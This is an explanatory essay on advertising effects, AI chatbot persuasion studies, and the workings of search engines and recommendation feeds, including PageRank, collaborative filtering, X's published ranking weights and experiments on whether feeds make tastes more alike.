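Blake and his colleagues could run experiments because all three worked with eBay. In 2012 eBay stopped paying for advertisements on Microsoft's search engine beside searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes". It kept 99.5 per cent of the clicks, because people used the free link just below. The company then stopped all its other Google search advertisements for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US marketing regions. The advertisements had added only 0.66 per cent to sales, too little to distinguish from zero.

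Companies often estimate the return on advertising from how closely their sales rise and fall with their spending. A simple calculation of this kind put eBay's return at more than 4,100 per cent, and one that allowed for differences between regions and dates still put it at more than 1,400 per cent. An experiment put it at minus 63 per cent. Most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought anyway, but the advertisements did increase purchases by new customers and by people who had bought only once or twice in the past year.

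Blake and his colleagues take their results as support for the informative view, because the advertisements worked on people who didn't know what eBay sold. The results are good evidence about search advertising by a famous company. But someone who searches for a guitar already wants a guitar, so these experiments were unlikely to show an advertiser creating a desire. Blake and his colleagues suggest that advertisements shown to people who aren't searching may do more to persuade.

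### Advertisements matched to personality

Advertisers might have more influence if they knew the personalities of their audience. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this on Facebook in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people by the pages they had "liked". The researchers had a database of people who had taken a personality test and shared their likes, so they knew, for example, that people who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted.

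In the first study, the researchers advertised a beauty retailer to women whose Facebook likes suggested they were introverted or extraverted, using advertisements written for each type. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, at about 15 purchases per 100,000 people compared with about 10, though they were no more likely to click. In a second study, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app if the advertisement matched how open they were to new experiences, but most of the difference came from people with low openness.

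In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the studies by Matz and her colleagues were not true experiments. The researchers chose which groups could see each advertisement, but Facebook's software chose the individuals within each group, favouring those it predicted would respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same group may therefore go to different people. Suppose that 15 in 100,000 of the women who saw the matched advertisement were going to buy anyway, compared with 10 in 100,000 of those who saw the mismatched one. The results would look just like the ones reported, even if neither advertisement persuaded anybody.

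Later work supports the objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) reports this "divergent delivery" in a real test, and warns marketers that such tests do not show cause and effect as a randomised experiment does. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* also found signs that Meta, which owns Facebook, had not distributed the study's advertisements at random. The crossword advertisement written for open people reached 29,277 of them but only 8,926 people with low openness. Matching may well have some effect, but its size in these studies is uncertain.

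Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing who sees which advertisement. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* drew on 1,552 political advertisements that British Facebook users had seen, and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people with a given level of openness. Participants saw some advertisements that matched their personality and some that didn't. A pop-up warned some participants that an advertisement might be aimed at them personally, but the matched advertisements were still more persuasive. If this holds generally, telling people about targeting isn't enough to protect them from it.

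Targeting may also change how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports experiments in which young internet users tended to accept the labels that targeted advertisements implied, such as "sophisticated" or "environmentally conscious". Someone who believes that an advertiser has studied her behaviour may treat its guess as information about who she is. The advertiser would then have shaped part of her character, even if the effect was good, such as leading her to recycle more.

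Chatbots can adapt an argument to one person during a conversation, and two studies from 2025 differ on how much this helps. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and education, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 80 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the shift in opinion. Training the models to persuade and telling them to pack in facts helped much more, but also made their claims less accurate.

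The larger study deserves more weight on personalisation. It suggests that a persuasive chatbot wins people over mostly by giving them many apparent reasons, in much the same way for everyone. Both studies were about public issues, where the chatbot only had to change people's opinions, whereas someone who agrees with a chatbot about shoes still has to decide to pay for them.

### Paying for media with attention

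Advertising can also influence people who never buy anything because of it. Shapiro and his colleagues describe television advertising as the implicit price of broadcasting, since viewers sit through the advertisements and the advertisers pay for the programmes. American companies spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019. Sinclair makes the same point about search engines and social networks, whose users give up information about themselves in exchange for the service. In 2012, 95 per cent of Google's revenue came from advertising.

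This influence doesn't depend on the advertisements working. When a soup company's commercial sells no extra soup, the television station still gets paid and still has the same reason as Steiner's channels to chase the largest audience. Even if one brand's advertisements raise its sales by only a per cent or two, the brands' combined spending determines which programmes exist.

Changes in how advertisers pay have also changed what media companies aim for. An advertiser pays the same for a page in a printed newspaper however readers respond, but when it pays by the click, the search engine or social network earns more if people click more. While a newspaper publisher needed people to buy the paper, a company that runs a feed needs them to stay, respond and leave a record from which it can predict their next response.

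Companies that make AI chatbots are now choosing how to pay for them. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one, placing them below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations, and said it did not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. The next month Anthropic announced that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements, partly because they would give it a reason to keep people talking. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so the promise was easy to make. But its reasoning fits the history of television, and a company that can place an advertisement under each answer earns more when people ask more questions, even if advertisers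 have no influence on the answers.

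## How do search engines and recommendation feeds decide what a person sees?

Search engines and recommendation feeds use computer systems to pick a few items for each person from a very large stock, whereas a newspaper editor chooses one front page for every reader. As with advertisements, a search engine bases its choice on the person's query, and a feed bases its choice on a prediction of how she will respond. Both are search-driven media, in which an item reaches someone because a system found it for her. Millions of people may still see the same item without an editor having decided that they should.

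### Links as votes

Early web search engines relied heavily on matching words, so a page about bread could rank higher by repeating "bread" fifty times. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, described a better method called PageRank. Mager explains in *Defining Algorithmic Ideology* that it values a page by the number and quality of links from other sites, much as academics judge a paper by who cites it.

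Each link counts as a vote, but some votes weigh more than others. A page splits its own score equally among the pages it links to, so the best vote comes from a high-scoring page with few links:

score = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × (sum of the votes the page receives)

N is the number of pages. The formula can be read as describing a reader who clicks on links at random, but who gets bored 15 per cent of the time and jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of her time she spends on it.

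Suppose there are only three pages about asthma. A hospital's page links to a magazine article, the article links to both the hospital and a patients' support group, and the group links to the hospital. Every page starts with a score of one third. In the first round, the hospital receives half of the article's score and all of the group's, so its new score is 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.333) = 0.475. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

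| | Hospital | Magazine | Support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.475 | 0.333 | 0.192 |
| After two rounds | 0.355 | 0.454 | 0.192 |
| Final scores | 0.397 | 0.388 | 0.215 |
| Final scores if the magazine drops its link to the group | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.050 |

The last row shows how a popular page can become more popular. A journalist updating the magazine article searches for asthma, finds the hospital at the top, and links only to that. The support group's score drops to 0.05, the lowest possible, although its page has not changed. The next journalist is then less likely to find the group and link to it.

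Links copied from the top of the search results are weaker evidence of quality, as copied votes are in Condorcet's example.

Mager reports that Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued as early as 2000 that search engines systematically prefer big, well-connected sites to small ones, contrary to the web's democratic promise. She also cites later studies of medical searches, in which established institutions and commercial health portals outranked self-help groups, so people saw more of orthodox medicine than of patients' own experience. Diaz's *Through the Google Goggles* (2005) describes a campaigner, Daniel Brandt, who went further and called PageRank "uniquely tyrannical". Brandt complained that Google buried relevant pages because they weren't popular enough.

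Diaz found Brandt's argument a stretch, since people had flocked to Google because it gave them what they wanted. But he thought a bias against new and little-known voices would matter even if nobody intended it and users were content. Both points seem right. Seeing the hospital first is useful to someone who wants to know the safe dose of a medicine, but less useful to someone who wants to know what it is like to live with asthma, who may never learn that the group exists.

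The three-page example exaggerates the problem. A search engine ranks only pages that fit the query, so a small site can rank first for an unusual search. Google has also long combined PageRank with many other signals.

### People like you

PageRank gives a page the same score for every user. *Collaborative filtering*, which researchers developed in the early 1990s to help people sort through email and online news, scores each item separately for each person. It predicts what someone will like from the reactions of people with similar past reactions.

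In the following example, +1 means that someone liked a video and −1 means that they disliked it. Nora hasn't seen the gardening video.

| | Jazz | Chess | Boxing | Baking | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | ? |
| Omar | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Pia | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Quinn | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A simple measure of similarity is the number of times two people agreed, minus the number of times they disagreed, divided by the number of videos both have seen. Omar always agreed with Nora, so his similarity is 1. Pia agreed three times out of four, which gives 0.5, and Quinn agreed once, which gives −0.5. To predict Nora's reaction, the system multiplies each person's reaction by their similarity to her, adds up the results and divides by the total of the similarities, ignoring minus signs:

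(1 × 1 + 0.5 × −1 + −0.5 × −1) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The system recommends the gardening video to Nora even though two of the three people disliked it. Quinn's dislike counts in the video's favour, because Nora and Quinn usually disagree. A majority vote would have rejected the video, and Steiner's broadcasters would have ignored Nora's taste until they had run out of bigger audiences, but a feed can cater to her at almost no cost.

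But the method can't recommend a video that nobody has watched, and it works badly for a person who resembles nobody else. Nora also can't tell whose tastes it has used to judge hers. Brown compares recommenders to insurers, who set a young man's premium by the accidents of other young men. An insurer can say which group he belongs to, but a recommender forms its own groups while looking for patterns, and even its engineers rarely know what those groups are. In 2018 Black users of Netflix noticed that the films it recommended to them often featured Black characters. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for its users' race. Brown thinks the pattern was an unintended result of using whatever predicted what people would watch.

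Large platforms now rarely compare users one pair at a time. X (formerly Twitter) represents each user's history and each post as a list of numbers. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and Nora's were 0.9 and 0.1. A post with 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for her, while one with 0.1 and 0.9 would score only 0.18. The small demonstration model that X (2026) released uses lists of 256 numbers, which the system learns from what people did, and none of the numbers has a name such as "likes gardening".

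### From billions of posts to one screen

No platform can make a careful prediction about every post for every user, so it narrows the stock in steps. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, divide the process into four stages, which Brown summarises:

1. In *moderation*, the platform removes or flags items that break its rules.
2. In *candidate generation*, it quickly picks out perhaps 500 items that might interest this user.
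3. In *ranking*, it gives each of these a score, mostly by predicting how she will respond.
4. In *re-ranking*, it looks at the list as a whole and might, for example, spread out posts that all come from one person.

The platform eliminates most items in the quick second stage. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that the stock can contain billions of items, so the platform doesn't analyse them in any depth at this point. If it picks 500 out of a billion, it discards all but one item in two million before making any careful prediction. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. Meta says Facebook mixes posts from people and interests a user is already connected to with posts from those she may not know yet.

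To rank the candidates, a platform needs one number for each, but people can respond to a post in many ways. It therefore combines its predictions in a *value model*. Brown gives a simplified one from Thorburn and colleagues:

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − penalties

P is the predicted probability of a response, and dwell time is how long the person stays on the item. The penalties are 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news, and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. Suppose a feed has to rank a thoughtful essay and a provocation for one reader, and neither incurs a penalty.

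| | Weight | Essay: prediction | Essay: adds | Provocation: prediction | Provocation: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Total | | | 2.36 | | 3.40 |

The reader is four times as likely to like the essay, but the feed ranks the provocative post first because she is more likely to argue with it, share it and spend time on it.

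The weights are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If a like counted for 8 points instead of 1, the essay would win narrowly, by 3.76 to 3.75. It would also win if the platform estimated more than about a 10 per cent chance that the provocation was clickbait, but the reader does not set the weights or the penalties.

Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform ranks posts by engagement alone, though critics often write as if platforms did. An article on Lawfare adds that platforms also use factors such as how recent a post is and how people answer surveys. Several of its authors work at Instagram and have an interest in defending the industry, but the penalties in published formulas support their account.

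Even so, a feed's data on people's behaviour doesn't show what they value, just as an observer couldn't tell what Frankfurt's addicts value by watching them. In Brown's example, a woman who stops scrolling for twelve seconds at a video may be enjoying it, watching it with contempt, or listening to her husband, and the system will probably show her similar videos in all three cases.

### What X published in 2026

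Most platforms keep their formulas secret, but X is an exception. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the code and update it every four weeks, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the first release followed ten days later. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought it did little to help anyone understand how X works. In August X also released the weights, as part of what it called, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, "the code that affects a post's visibility".

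X's notes on the code describe a process much like the four stages. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that match her list of numbers. It removes posts that are too old, that she has already seen, or that come from people she has blocked. A version of the model behind Grok, X's chatbot, then predicts how likely she is to like, reply to, share or report each remaining post, among other actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's study of the August code, reports that the system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and shows the user 35. The other 15 are spares, because X runs some of its moderation last and may have to drop a few posts.

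These were some of the weights in August, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, JOPR and Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, report them:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to the post | 20 |
| Replies, quotes the post or sends it in a private message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
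| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

JOPR explains that the weights in this table multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will respond in a certain way, not the number of people who already have. If there is one chance in 10,000 that she will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, about what it gains from a 5 per cent chance that she will like it. Reports need a large weight because they are so rare. As soon as the table appeared, people misread it by dividing the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes.

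Under X's weights, the essay scores 0.52 and the provocation 1.92 if dwell time is in minutes and every share is a copied link, a much wider gap than before. But the essay scores higher if the reader's chance of tapping "not interested" is a little over three percentage points greater for the provocation. X's formula therefore takes annoyance into account, as long as readers habitually press that button. A reader who writes an angry reply and moves on raises the score of the next provocation. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

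X says that it has removed every "hand-engineered feature" from the system, meaning rules that engineers write about what makes a post relevant. That may be true of the predictions, but X's staff still decide how much each predicted response is worth. They also adjust the total afterwards, and JOPR found several of these adjustments in the August code:

- When one author has several posts in the running, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a quarter.
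- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts she does follow.
- X can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about the fifteenth place in the feed.
- Near the end, the system trades some score for variety by penalising posts that are too similar to others on the list.

The third adjustment is meant to solve the problem of the asthma support group by giving unknown authors a chance that ranking by popularity would deny them. X also respects a user's choices to some extent. It applies stricter visibility rules to posts from strangers than to posts from people she follows, so a post may reach only its author's followers.

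The weights change often. In the formula Twitter released in 2023, a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026 it was worth five. By early December, Mick reports, X had raised the penalty for "not interested" from 43.2 to 55.72 and the value of a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore grew relative to a reply but shrank slightly relative to a like, from about 86 likes to 79. These changes affected what people saw on X, though few users will have noticed them.

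X is also only one company, and researchers can't tell from a formula alone what a feed does in practice. They have to look at the posts people receive. A study summarised by Nature Asia (2026) found that X's algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, although the list of weights includes nothing about politics or newspapers.

### Makers learn what ranks

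People make things with feeds and search engines in mind, so these systems affect what gets made as well as what gets seen. A platform tries out an enormous number of items on its users and shows the ones that get a response to more people. Makers see which items spread and produce more like them. Over time this becomes a search for ways of writing, filming and talking that spread, and nobody needs to direct it.

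Website owners adapted first, studying what Google rewarded and changing their pages to suit, a practice known as *search engine optimisation*. Some of this helped readers, as when owners wrote clearer titles, and some was trickery, such as buying links. Mager cites a description of Google's response as a system of "punishments and rewards", in which sites that follow its rules rank well and sites that break them sink or disappear from the results. She stresses that nobody forces owners to comply. They do it because they want readers, and readers come through Google.

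Creators on video platforms adapt in similar ways. YouTube lets them upload up to three thumbnails (the small still pictures that advertise a video) and shows each to some of the audience to find out which leads to the most viewing. Creators also change how they speak, without YouTube or TikTok having to tell them to. The linguist Adam Aleksic, who makes short videos about words, has described speaking faster and stressing more words than he would in conversation, so that viewers don't scroll away.

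X's published code makes the process unusually easy to follow. When the first version appeared in January, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that people "wasted no time tearing it apart" to find out what gets a post seen. Old tricks such as adding many hashtags no longer seemed to help much. After the August release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians how video, reply chains and links affect their posts' reach. Mick now studies each release with an AI model and publishes lists of what the formula rewards.

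X has responded by trying to catch people who tailor their posts to the formula. In November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and by early December its system was looking up these labels while building each feed. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count towards the score of a post with the reply label. Mick thinks this rule is already in force but can't confirm it, because one switch isn't in the public code. There is also a label for "copy link bait", an obvious trick once people know that a copied link is worth 20 points. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned of the risk of such tricks in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, when Twitter published its formula in 2023, but it also saw a benefit in users learning that they could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want.

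Adapting to feeds can also change what people do offline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reports that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, and attributes this jointly to the platforms' design and their users' behaviour. As a result, even voters who never open X may hear ruder politicians.

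In mass culture, film studios and broadcasters also copied whatever sold, but a studio might release a few dozen films a year and wait months to learn how each had done. Someone who posts videos can try a new opening line every day and know by the evening whether it worked. A feed can also reward work for an audience too small to interest a studio, so makers don't all adapt in the same direction, and a chess teacher, for example, copies other chess teachers.

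### Answers and videos made to order

Until recently, search-driven media could only find things that already existed. AI models can now write or film something new in response.

Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States in May 2024. The following year it added AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. AI Mode breaks a question into several searches and runs them at the same time, then a language model writes a single answer from the pages found, with links to some of them. Ranking still determines which pages the model works from.

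When an AI answer replaces a list of results, the reader may miss the lower-ranked pages. If the asthma support group comes ninth in the ordinary results, a patient reader can scroll down and find it. But an answer written from the top five pages leaves out the group, and the reader won't learn of any disagreement between the group and the hospital unless the answer includes it. Few readers click through to the sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. Part of the gap may arise because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short text can answer.

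Website owners have also started to adapt to AI-written answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, in *GEO* (2023), tested which changes to web pages made these answers draw on them more. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40 per cent, while repeating keywords, an old search optimisation tactic, did little or nothing. This may encourage owners to support their claims better, or only to appear to do so.

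AI models can also generate the content of a feed. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, both offering feeds of short AI-generated videos. OpenAI said that it was not optimising Sora's feed for the time people spent on it, and that it wanted users to make videos more than watch them. Other platforms have had to decide how much AI-generated material to allow. X, which uses its own AI model to rank posts, has an automatic label, "llm slop", for AI-written replies to posts by big accounts.

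Generated video makes the second search much faster. A person who once had to film three openings to compare them can produce a hundred in an afternoon and see which does best in the feed. It could also remove one of the limits of collaborative filtering, which can offer Nora only videos that somebody has already made and other people have already watched. A system that predicts she would stop for a certain kind of gardening video could generate it for her. Vibes and Sora did not do this when they launched, since a person still had to think of each video and describe it.

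## Do recommendation feeds make people more alike?

Recommendation feeds can make people more alike or less alike, depending on how a feed picks items and what people would have seen without it. A feed can also narrow what each user sees while making users more different from one another, so whether people become more alike and whether each person's range shrinks are separate questions. Most feeds mix items that are popular with everybody and items that suit the individual user. A 2006 experiment on music is still the clearest study of the effect of popularity alone.

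### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero, so a song could become a hit in one world and fail in another.

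In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads, and unpopular ones a smaller share, than among visitors who chose without seeing the download counts. Seeing the counts also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

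The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. In a second, the researchers listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. This was probably partly because people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list.

If all 48 songs were equally popular, the chance that two random downloads were of the same song would be about 2 per cent. If one song took 20 per cent of the downloads and the others shared the rest equally, the chance would be just over 5 per cent. So visitors to the same world became more alike, but visitors to different worlds did not, since each world had its own hits. Similarly, if eight towns each have a record shop with its own chart, they will probably end up with different favourites, but a single worldwide chart would tend to give them all the same ones.

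Salganik and Watts later showed some visitors false download counts, which made the least popular songs look the most popular. They reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) that for most songs the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. People were evidently using the counts to decide what was worth hearing, and many lost interest when the counts misled them.

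Visitors to Music Lab could take part only once and couldn't talk to each other, so Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets. But a feed can show each user different songs, whereas every visitor to a Music Lab world saw the same download counts.

### Shops and podcasts

The largest early test of personal recommendations ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's biggest retailers. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports that the retailer showed a tenth of its visitors products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed. Another tenth saw products that people who bought the item had also bought, and the rest saw no recommendations. The experiment covered about 1.1 million people and 82,290 products.

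Both panels made sales more concentrated on popular kinds of product, and the panel based on purchases had the stronger effect. Niche products also gained sales, but less than popular ones did. For example, if recommendations raise sales of popular products from 90 to 138 and of niche products from 10 to 12, the niche products' share falls from 10 per cent to 8.

Sales totals are an imperfect guide to how alike customers are. Suppose ten customers buy two things each. If five buy two As and the other five buy two Bs, the shop sells ten of each, and the two groups have no purchases in common. If all ten buy one A and one B, the totals are the same, but every customer has bought the same things. Lee and Hosanagar therefore also looked at which products people bought together. They found that recommendations led people to explore new products, but similar customers explored the same ones.

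There was no clear change in the range of products each person bought. This is weak evidence, because only 16,774 visitors bought anything during the fortnight and most of those bought a single item.

A 2019 experiment by Spotify, the music streaming company, had the opposite result. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed it in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. It covered 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service, all of whom saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". Some saw the podcasts most popular with people of their own age, gender and country, an approach familiar from older media. The others saw podcasts that Spotify predicted they would like, based on the music they played.

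Personalised shelves led to 29 per cent more podcast plays. To measure range, the researchers sorted podcasts into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated the entropy of each listener's plays. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their plays equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who played any podcast, the average score was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised shelves. But listeners' mixes of categories were about 6 per cent further from the average mix, so their listening had become less alike.

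The researchers estimated that range also fell among people who would have played podcasts without the personalised shelf. This suggests the drop wasn't only due to the shelf attracting new listeners, who might have narrow tastes. Personalisation also reduced the range of what people played from other parts of the app by about 3 per cent.

| | Lee and Hosanagar | Holtz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
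| Items | Shop products | Podcasts |
| What the comparison group saw | No recommendations | The most popular podcasts for their age, gender and country |
| Difference between people | Probably fell | Rose by about 6% |
| Range within a person | No clear change | Fell by about 12% |

Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to different measures, algorithms and settings. The comparison groups probably matter too. In the podcast comparison group, everybody of the same age, gender and country saw the same ten popular podcasts. This pushed them strongly towards the same choices, so almost any personal recommendation would have made them less alike. The shoppers in the other comparison group saw no recommendation panel, so only the rest of the shop pushed them towards the same products.

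Both experiments are now old, and recommenders have improved a good deal. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models how two million American Netflix users chose among about 7,000 films and shows. A version from June 2026 estimates that people would watch 12 per cent less if Netflix recommended whatever was most popular, and 4 per cent less if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier. In both cases their viewing would also be much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16 per cent and add hardly any diversity.

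Moderately popular titles gain the most from Netflix's current system, because they appeal strongly to a sizeable group but not to everyone. Netflix employed or paid all six researchers, and the figures on diversity are predictions from a model. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that changed what Netflix recommended, and it predicted fairly accurately which titles people would switch to. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a personalised feed makes people less alike than a bestseller list would. It can't show what they would watch if nobody recommended anything.

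### Does each person's range shrink?

The Spotify experiment lasted two weeks and involved people who were new to podcasts. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied music, using the July 2019 listening of more than 100 million subscribers. They mapped songs so that those often found on the same playlists lay close together, then measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. By this measure, a listener who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant has a wider range than one who plays two Beatles songs.

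In one study of Spotify users, the vast majority chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify chose for them. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 tended to play more from their own collections and less from Spotify's selections. But people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new, in which case the recommendations needn't have narrowed anyone's taste. Spotify's selections included playlists by human editors, so we can't attribute the whole difference to algorithms.

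Spotify has a commercial reason to worry about narrow listening. Among equally active users, those with wide-ranging taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave. If variety itself keeps people subscribed, a feed designed only to get the next play will eventually lose the company money. But a love of music may explain both why people listen widely and why they stay.

Some recommendations broaden listening. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of the French streaming service Deezer, reports that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors can have opposite effects on the variety of a person's listening, depending on the kind of listener. Popular French radio stations repeated songs more than Deezer's users did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. Someone who switches from radio to streaming may therefore hear fewer repeats but also fewer obscure artists.

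In *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, Coavoux and Aussant (2025) compared people who use streaming services with similar people who don't. Their results suggest that streaming increases the variety of what people watch and listen to, and that the effect is much larger for television shows than for music or films. But streaming also widened the gap in variety between social groups. The comparison can't rule out that people with broad curiosity are more likely to subscribe.

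This doesn't contradict the Spotify findings. A woman who used to own forty records and can now stream fifty million songs may listen to a much wider range of music than before, even if the songs Spotify picks for her are more alike than the ones she picks herself. Whether her range keeps growing may depend on how often she lets Spotify choose.

### Two simulated years

A platform trains its recommender on people's choices, which are partly shaped by its earlier recommendations. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) models one possible result, in which recommenders push each person towards new products, but often the same new products as everyone else. Researchers have to simulate this effect because no company will run two versions of its shop for two years to test it.

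*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) trained a recommender on the first six months of real Amazon purchase data from 2,191 Americans, then simulated the same shoppers buying for 24 months. Each simulated purchase had a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, of coming from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the shopper picked from a mixture of bestsellers, past purchases and random unfamiliar items. The recommender learned from the new purchases every month.

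The researchers measured similarity between shoppers with the Jaccard index, the overlap measure in the example of Ann, Ben and Cara. The effect of always following recommendations depended heavily on the recommender. With LightGCN, similarity was 110 per cent higher than when shoppers never followed recommendations, because it offered everybody the 20 most popular items. With NeuMF, similarity was 33 per cent lower. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender tested, so a shop wouldn't necessarily have to accept worse predictions to keep its customers different from one another.

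In February 2026, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues published a second simulation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, using Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm.

| Data and date | Recommender | Similarity between users, full adoption compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | LightGCN | 110% higher |
| Amazon, 2025 | NeuMF | 33% lower |
| Amazon, 2026 | SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | More than doubled |
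| Last.fm, 2026 | DCN-V2 | About 15% higher, the largest rise |
| Last.fm, 2026 | ItemKNN | Slightly lower |

Similarity rose much less on Last.fm, where the simulation had 366 listeners and 9,254 artists, than on Amazon, where it had 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items. With so many artists, people's lists overlapped little to begin with, and most of the extra plays of popular artists came from people who already listened to them. On Amazon, SpectralCF drew new buyers to the bestsellers. In one example, coffee sold 36 per cent more and electrical outlets 86 per cent less when shoppers followed 80 per cent of recommendations than when they followed 20 per cent.

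The results also depend on details of the simulation. SpectralCF and BPR raised similarity only moderately in the 2025 simulation but more than doubled it in the 2026 one, which used data from the same source. The 2026 simulation used different shoppers and retrained the recommenders on a longer stretch of data. A real platform's retraining schedule could matter just as much, and outsiders seldom know it.

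The effect on the variety of each person's purchases is harder to interpret. In both simulations, shoppers who followed more recommendations generally spread their purchases more evenly. But in the 2026 simulation, the spread became less even over the months, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion. They report this decline at every adoption rate they simulated, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause.

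Their measure, the Gini coefficient, may also overstate the decline. It is 0 when a person has bought everything on their list equally often and approaches 1 when most of their purchases are of one thing. Someone who has bought coffee 20 times and tea once scores 0.45. If they then buy cocoa once, their score rises to 0.58, which the researchers would count as a loss of diversity, although the person now buys three things instead of two. A rising score may therefore mean only that people keep buying their favourites while trying other things.

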